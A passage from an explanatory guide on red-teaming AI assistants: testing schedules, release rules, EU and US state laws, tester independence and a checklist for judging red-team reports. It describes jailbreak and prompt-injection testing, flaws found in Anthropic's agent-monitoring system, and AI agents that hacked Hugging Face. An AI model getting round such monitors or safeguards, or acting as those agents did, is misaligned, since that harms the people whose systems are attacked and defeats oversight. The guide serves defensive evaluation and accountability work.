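| Newly published attack | The attack, adapted to the assistant |
| Security incident | The route the attacker used, and variants of it |

The first row is easy to miss when a supplier updates a hosted model without changing its name. The developer can ask for a fixed version, or run a small set of saved attacks every day and watch for a sudden change in the results. An accident during testing, such as AISI's in July 2026, also calls for a review of the test set-up.

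Other tests should run on a regular schedule, because attackers improve even when the assistant stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues found that the same Gemini model resisted a newer attacker far less often than an older attacker. A developer who retested only after changing the product would miss such a drop in resistance.

How often to test depends on how good the tests are. Suppose the team tests every *T* months and each test has a probability *d* of finding a given flaw. A flaw that appears at a random moment waits *T*/2 months, on average, for the first test, and every test that misses it adds another *T*. The average time to discovery is therefore

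*T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

A quarterly test that finds half of all flaws and a monthly test that finds a fifth of them both take 4.5 months on average to find a given flaw. The formula assumes that each test is a new search. If the monthly test repeats the same attacks, it will probably keep missing the same flaws. This is a good reason to combine frequent automated tests with occasional thorough attacks by people.

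### Release decisions and unfixed findings

Some findings will still be unresolved when the product is due for release. The company should decide beforehand which kinds of finding will block the release, because the pressure to reinterpret findings is greatest in the last week. For the email assistant, the rule might be that the product cannot be released while a stranger can use it to cause harm at level 4 or above. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date needs the authority to enforce the rule, and if an exception is made, the company should record which senior manager granted it.

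An unfixed finding needs an owner, a temporary measure to limit the damage, and a date on which permission to leave it unfixed expires. Without that date, organisations tend to keep accepting the risk after their reasons for accepting it have gone. Customers may also need a warning if they can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a mailbox that holds contracts.

Publishing an unfixed weakness warns customers, but it also helps attackers. While the new safeguards were still in testing, OpenAI described what GPT-Red had done to its office vending machine, which put little at risk beyond the machine's stock. A product with thousands of customers needs an agreed period for repairs before the tester publishes.

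### A duty to test and a duty to publish

The EU requires adversarial testing by law. California, New York and Illinois instead require developers to publish how they manage risk and to follow what they publish. All four laws concern developers of very large models, and none of them would require the company behind the email assistant to test it unless that company had also trained such a model.

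| Law | Testing | Publishing and reporting | How often | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adversarial testing required by name | Under a voluntary code, a framework and a model report for the EU's AI Office | Full assessment before release, framework review every 12 months | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | No adversarial testing by name | Public framework, public report on each new model | Report at each release, framework review every year | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part |
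| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus an audit report | As in California, plus an audit every year from 2028 | As in California, plus an independent auditor |

#### The EU AI Act

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, these providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The European Commission's *Recital 114* page says they should do this in particular before first putting a model on the market, and may use internal or independent outside testers.

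The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice said in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. A signatory carries out a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which may be based on time, computing power, stage of development, or the tools and users a model gains. It reviews its framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on the framework.

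The code lists red-teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and simulations. But a signatory can't treat it as optional, because Article 55 names adversarial testing and the code states that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as an example, but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the same model could pass or fail depending on whether the company measures attack success on a single attempt or within a hundred attempts.

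The AI Office can partly check this because signatories must send it a report before release. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification for release would no longer hold. This would be a useful habit for any developer who accepts a risk. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a company that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

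Under the code, the company first decides whether to release a model. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for safeguards that attackers may get round and for abilities that the tests missed. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 93 of the Act lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

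Two other rules in the code affect repairs. Signatories may not train their models on the inputs or outputs of tests that independent evaluators run after release unless the evaluators give permission, which helps keep those tests useful for later versions. Signatories also may not delay an evaluator's publication of a finding for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. That deadline is realistic for adding a new filter but probably too short for retraining a large model.

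#### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which involves far greater harm than the theft of one contract. They define it as the risk of an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon.

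California's law has been in force since January 2026. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses third parties and considers the assessments when deciding on a release. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

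The framework must therefore cover assessment, but the company chooses the method. A developer could rely on capability benchmarks and never hire anyone to attempt a jailbreak. But if a company promises in its framework to red-team before every release, that promise becomes a legal duty, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

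New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Legislators dropped a third-party audit requirement from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

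Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The state was the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay matters more for the audits than for the frameworks, which the same companies will already have to publish in California and New York.

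Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and whether its internal controls give senior staff real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

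In this compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did the testing promised in its framework, such as 500 attempts by outside experts, and does not have to attack a model. A developer that promised only 20 attempts by two employees can therefore pass with a test that would have missed most flaws. Europe's rules for banks also regulate who may carry out the tests.

None of the three states approves models before release, though New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement covering ownership and contact details. All three states require reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An ordinary red-team finding would seldom qualify, because most of the definition concerns actual harm, and the part on models that deceive their developers excludes tests designed to elicit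 deception.

#### Voluntary standards

For a product like the email assistant, voluntary guidance is often more relevant than these laws. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends testing before deployment and regularly during use, and its 2024 profile for generative AI suggests red-teaming against attacks such as prompt injection. However, the three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a developer that commits to NIST's guidance in its own framework could become bound by it.

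The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software, and the government intends to use it as the basis for a standard from the European standards body ETSI. A customer who wants the email assistant tested can require such a standard in the contract. The contract can also specify which attacks to test, how often to test and the deadline for repairs, which the laws do not set.

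## How the red team's independence and access affect its credibility

A customer who insists on a red-team test still has to decide how much to trust the report. Suppose the developer of the email assistant hires a security firm and publishes the firm's finding that no attack extracted a confidential document. Even if the firm is skilled and honest, it wants more work from the developer, and the developer decided which parts of the assistant the firm could attack. The customer also can't tell whether another firm found a flaw earlier but wasn't allowed to publish it.

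### Who controls the test

A red team can be independent in some ways and not in others. It depends on who employs and pays the testers, who chooses them, who sets the scope, who scores the attacks, who may publish the results and who can end the relationship. The usual answers are these:

| | In-house team | Contractor | Government institute | Academics | Unpaid outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
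| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Government | University or funders, sometimes a developer | Nobody |
| Who chooses the testers? | Developer | Developer | Institute | Themselves | Themselves |
| Who sets the scope? | Developer | Developer, by contract | Institute, within the access it gets | Themselves, within the access they get | Themselves, within the terms of service |
| Who scores? | The team | Contractor or developer | Institute | Themselves | Themselves |
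| Who may publish? | Developer | Usually the developer | Institute, within its agreements | Themselves | Themselves, at some legal risk |
| Who can end it? | Developer | Developer | Either side | Either side | Either side |

An in-house team gains some independence if it reports to someone other than the head of the product, but the company still decides what to tell the public. In all five cases, the developer can stop the testing, even if only by closing a tester's account.

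*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "design authority", which is control over what to test and how, from "infrastructure authority", which is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes, it found that evaluators with design authority but not infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts evaluators as independent only if they can carry on without their suppliers' approval.

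The distinction is still useful because it shows how someone can contribute a lot to a test but control little of it. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Similarly, a Khmer speaker hired by the email assistant's developer to write attacks may find a serious weakness but has no say if the developer scores a partial leak as a failed attack.

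Money is the most obvious source of bias, and it can push results in either direction. A contractor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, while a company that sells defences gains from alarming results. People can manage financial conflicts by disclosing their interests and withdrawing from some decisions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify.

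Personal shareholdings are a particular problem in this field because many of the experts own part of the companies they would be testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of such interests, waiting periods before auditors join a company they have audited, and limits on what else auditors may sell to companies they audit. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sold his stake in Anthropic after joining AISI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

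### Sponsors, owners and donors

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena involved both government institutes and developers whose models were being tested. AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, all of which had models in the contest, and another five work for the UK and US institutes.

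The developers had some control over money, scope and publication, but they did not choose the attackers. The attackers saw only false names for the models, and a fixed procedure was used to judge which attacks had succeeded. The main finding, that people broke every model, is more credible with the developers' names on it because it goes against their interest.

The ranking deserves more suspicion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last. Dziemian and colleagues do not name Google among the companies that helped with the scenarios. A company could unintentionally favour its own model by proposing scenarios of a kind it had already trained the model to handle. But contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 final scenarios, so a few unlucky ones can't explain its poor result. The organisers could settle the matter by publishing who proposed each scenario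 and recalculating the ranking without each company's contributions.

A difference in settings may matter more than the sponsorship. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan, which runs the arena, also depends on the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes for its October 2026 contest. Having several rival sponsors gives some protection against favouritism, because the others would object to a contest that favoured one of them, but it doesn't protect against interests they share, such as keeping the hardest scenarios out.

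Ownership of a testing tool can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose testing tools more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source version. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes the tool as now part of OpenAI. A company that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a rival's is therefore relying on a tool that OpenAI owns.

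OpenAI's control of Promptfoo does not make the tool's results wrong. Anyone can read the open-source code, run it on any model and continue the project separately if OpenAI neglects it. The more likely risk is a gradual one, because OpenAI decides which new attacks its staff add first and may delay those that make its own models look bad. Someone who uses the tool only to test their own email assistant faces little risk, because they can check any reported theft against the mail log.

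Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance covers two different relationships. In the first, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs, and Siva Kumar says the gifts are unrestricted so that Microsoft does not direct the research. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for one of its groups. If every lab got that much, the total was $450,000. Microsoft gave up control over the topics and publications, but it chose the recipients and can choose others next time. Gifts of this size are unlikely to make a well-funded lab much more loyal to Microsoft, though they may matter more to a poor one.

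In the second, specialists join Microsoft's own red-teaming. They are closer to contractors, since Microsoft invites them and decides what needs testing. A statement that a member of the alliance tested a system could therefore refer to a professor with complete freedom or a consultant with very little.

Government institutes have funding that is independent of developers, but they often depend on developers for access. The British institute has £360 million of public funding and about 100 staff, but it has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models. It works with several of them under voluntary agreements, according to Beaumont (2025) in *Our 2025 year in review*. Because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, a lack of published findings about a model is not evidence that the model is safe.

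Institutes may also work with companies to develop methods that could be used to test those companies' models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with the US institute on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests. Microsoft has extensive knowledge of the subject, but companies that help write tests also learn what the tests contain.

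### What outsiders can reach

Customers learn of a flaw only if the testers find it and someone publishes it. Better access mainly raises the chance that testers find the flaw, and greater independence mainly raises the chance that someone publishes it.

Suppose an in-house team would find a certain flaw in the email assistant 60% of the time, but the developer would publish the finding only half the time. An outside team would find the flaw 25% of the time and always publish it. Customers would hear of the flaw 30% of the time with the in-house team and 25% of the time with the outside team, so the two tests are about equally useful to them. Suppose also that a customer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the flaw exists, and that neither team raises false alarms. A report with no findings should then lower that estimate to 41% if it comes from the in-house team and 43% if it comes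 from the outside team. The same report from a team with the in-house team's knowledge and the outside team's freedom to publish would lower it to 29%.

Outsiders usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), the connection software uses to send it requests. This is close to the access a real attacker has, but it limits what they can learn. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco used an automated search that rewrites requests after reading the replies. The search drew a response to 91.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8 but 56.1% on Fable 5. Among the requests each model answered, it succeeded at almost the same rate (10.1% and 9.7%), so much of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. An outsider can't easily tell whether the model or a filter withheld the reply, which matters because a later update may change only one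 of them.

Outside testers may also get a version that differs from the one customers use. A developer might give them an early copy so they can finish before launch, then retrain the model or add a tool. It might remove the filters so they can study the model alone. Both are reasonable, but a reader needs to know which version the testers had. The developer can help by letting them repeat their best attacks on the final product.

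Testing time is often short as well. In the spring of 2026, AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Equally skilled outsiders with only an afternoon might have reported that the safeguards held.

### Testers inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices. They could attack internal systems, question the engineers and check what staff told them against the company's logs. An API test can't show, for example, whether anyone reads a monitoring system's alarms.

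In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one of them as very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that access mattered.

In the second assessment, METR and the research group Redwood went to OpenAI to investigate the agents that had hacked Hugging Face. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two because they had further questions. Even so, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. "Employee-like" access may therefore fall well short of the access an employee has.

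Developers have several objections to giving outside testers access. The testers may learn trade secrets, including ones they overhear, and take them to a competitor. If their passwords or notes leak, an attacker might steal a model or remove its safeguards. A critical report may damage the company's reputation, and a court may order the company to hand it over, as a US court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Since the assessments are voluntary, a company that allows them takes on risks that a competitor can avoid by refusing.

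Charnock and colleagues answer the security objection by pointing out that on-site testing can be safer than remote testing, because the data need not leave the building. Evaluators can use company laptops, have their activity logged and accept a waiting period before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they examined. These precautions deal with leaks fairly well but do less to protect the company from embarrassment, which Charnock and colleagues largely accept as a consequence of honest scrutiny.

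The contract determines how much the public learns. Under one set of recommendations, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome conclusions, and the evaluators would state whether the deletions affected the conclusions. Serious problems would be reported to the developer's board or another oversight body.

One concession they mention to reassure companies, letting the developer withdraw before publication, would undermine much of this. Suppose five of ten assessments uncover a serious problem, and developers withdraw from three of those five. Readers would see seven reports, five of which (71%) found nothing serious, when the true share is 50%. Contracts with such a clause should at least require an announcement that an assessment took place and that the developer withdrew.

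Withholding evidence during the assessment can have the same effect as withdrawing afterwards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding. A developer that refuses to show how its email filter works would then get no verdict on the filter instead of a pass.

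The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised ongoing access. A permanent presence would let evaluators follow changes and check fixes. It would also give them time to befriend the company's staff and adopt its assumptions, so the organisation that sends them should rotate them.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

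Some useful testers have no agreement with the developer. A researcher who jailbreaks a model may break the developer's terms of service, lose their account and be threatened with legal action, even if they only meant to report a weakness. Cautious researchers may therefore avoid testing the system, or may find a flaw and not report it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued by the developer if they acted in good faith and followed established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would stop the developer from closing their accounts for the same work. The proposal's most important condition was that the developer not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Otherwise a developer could decide that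 anyone who embarrassed it had acted in bad faith.

The best objection is that someone who wants a recipe for a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and from the outside looks the same as a real one until the real one reports the flaw. A developer might also have to leave an account open while its user generates dangerous text. Registering researchers in advance would reduce this problem, since an outside body could check their identities and the developer could monitor their accounts more closely. But it would exclude curious amateurs, who can be good at red-teaming. The top performer on Gray Swan's first platform, for example, was a lawyer.

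A safe harbour also covers only what the developer has the power to permit. The email assistant's developer can promise not to sue a researcher who attacks the assistant from a private account, but it can't make that promise on behalf of the company that hosts the mail or a stranger whose messages the researcher reads.

### What happened when auditors stopped answering to their clients

The best evidence that independence changes findings comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards, including a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant and the possible loss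 of an auditor's licence for false reports.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to use these private auditors. For a randomly chosen half of the plants in each region, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
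- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how well its readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were above it. Repeat measurements at ordinary plants showed that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not just bring in better ones.

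The plants also responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of each, and it doesn't prove that changing who pays is enough. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, but this comparison was not randomised.

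In the old audit market, plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit would have cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. A remarkably cheap red-team test should raise the same suspicion.

The other parallel is that the client can shop around. Suppose the email assistant has a flaw that each security firm has a 30% chance of missing. If the developer hires three firms separately, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The developer can then publish that firm's report and keep the others private without anyone lying.

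Red-teaming results are harder to check than pollution readings, because an attack on an AI system may work one day and fail the next by chance, whereas engineers can measure the same chimney twice. Checking a red team's results would require many reruns, or copies of the system with planted flaws so that the right answer is known. AI developers also lose more than a polluting plant does if they fail to discover a weakness, because criminals may exploit it. This gives them a reason to want an honest private report, but much less reason to want an honest public one.

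### When developers and outsiders test the same AI model

Developers and outside testers often report different results for the same AI model, but they also use different methods, which may explain the gap. For example, Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most resistant model yet on a benchmark of prompt injections, while Franco, testing from outside, found it the weakest of three Anthropic models against jailbreaks. These findings do not contradict each other, because the two tests used different kinds of attack.

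Even the decline that Franco measured is uncertain, because he used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than he had used for Fable 5. The largest change was in attacks that rewrite a request persuasively and try it once, which succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Some of that increase may be due to a more persuasive attacker. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much.

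In another case, the developer reported a higher attack success rate than the arena did. Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in its browser tests without safeguards, whereas the arena's figure for the same model was 0.5%. Part of the difference comes from the arena's rule about hiding the attack from the user. Without that rule, its rate would have been about 2%. The remaining fourfold gap could easily come from the attackers, because Anthropic used an adaptive program. Neither case is evidence that independence changed the result.

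Outsiders have also found flaws that the developers had missed, as METR did at Anthropic. In another case, AISI tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' cooperation, and Beaumont reports that it found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. These cases are good evidence that additional skilled testers are worth having, but weaker evidence for the value of independence, because a second in-house team with the same time and access might have found many of the same flaws.

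A fairer comparison would give an in-house team and an outside team the same version of the email assistant, the same documents and the same number of days. Each team would give its findings to a third party before the developer saw them. If the two lists were equally good but only the outsiders' findings were published, the problem would be with publication. If the outsiders' list was better, the developer would have reason to change who does the testing.

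### Europe's rules for testing financial firms

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires all but the smallest financial firms to have independent testers check their important systems at least once a year. The testers may be the firm's own employees if the firm avoids conflicts of interest.

Authorities also select larger or riskier firms for threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. The testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm and attack its live systems, while the staff who defend those systems do not know that a test is under way. The rules on who may attack are stricter here:

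- Banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant must always use outside testers.
- Other selected firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in outside testers every third test. At one test every three years, that means once in nine years.
- The specialists who study which attackers threaten the firm must always come from outside.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) treats a mixed team of employees and outsiders as internal, so a firm can't meet a requirement for outside testers by adding one consultant to its own staff. An outside team normally needs a manager with five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references. Employees who act as testers must have worked for the firm or its group for at least a year.

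The firm chooses and pays its outside testers, as a plant in Gujarat did. But the authority can block testers it thinks fall short of the requirements, and it must approve the scope and the plan of attack. A firm that wanted an easy test would therefore need the authority to accept weak testers, a narrow scope or an undemanding plan. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, far longer than most outsiders get with an AI model.

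Under the rules, testers start with roughly what a real attacker could discover. If they get stuck, the firm's small control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or an account inside the network, so they can test the next stage. For the email assistant, testers who could not get past the filter might receive a copy of the assistant with the filter off. The report would then show both how well the filter worked and what would happen if someone got past it.

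Afterwards, the firm must give the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing each weakness, with an analysis of its cause. The authority then certifies that the test followed the rules, not that the firm is secure. The testers may not disclose results without authorisation, so the public usually learns very little. Secrecy is sensible for live banking systems, but it means customers have to trust the authority.

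These rules can apply to AI products indirectly. A supplier whose service supports a bank's critical functions must agree in its contract to take part in such tests. If a bank relied on the email assistant for such functions, the assistant's developer could face a 12-week attack by testers it did not choose.

### A checklist for reading a published report

A theft recorded in the mail log is a real finding whoever paid for the test, but a report that nothing went wrong depends far more on trust. These questions help in deciding how much to give it:

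1. **Which system did the team attack?** The report should name the version, tools, filters and permissions, and list any differences from the product on sale.
2. **Who were the attackers?** Look for their skills, their access to the system's internals, and the time or number of attempts they had.
3. **Who paid and chose them?** Look for other business with the developer, shares in it or its rivals, and products that the testers sell.
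4. **Who set the scope?** An honest report lists what the team was not allowed to attack, and why.
5. **What counted as success?** The definition should come from before the test, and someone should have checked a sample of the verdicts by hand.
6. **What does the percentage count?** The report should say whether it counts attempts or goals, and how many attempts the team made at each goal.
7. **Did the attackers know the defence and adapt to it?** If they used only a fixed list of old attacks, expect a determined attacker to do better.
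8. **What did they leave untried?** Check the techniques, entry points and languages against the ways you would use the product.
9. **Would they have found a flaw?** The most convincing evidence is that the same team, using the same methods, found one planted in a similar system.
10. **Who could change or block the report?** The testers should say whether the developer removed anything important. The developer should say how many other tests it commissioned and whether it published them all.
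11. **What happened next?** Each serious finding needs a repair, a retest by someone who did not design the repair, or a named person who accepted the risk.
12. **Can anyone check the work?** If the attacks are too dangerous to publish, a government institute or another trusted team should have been able to rerun them.
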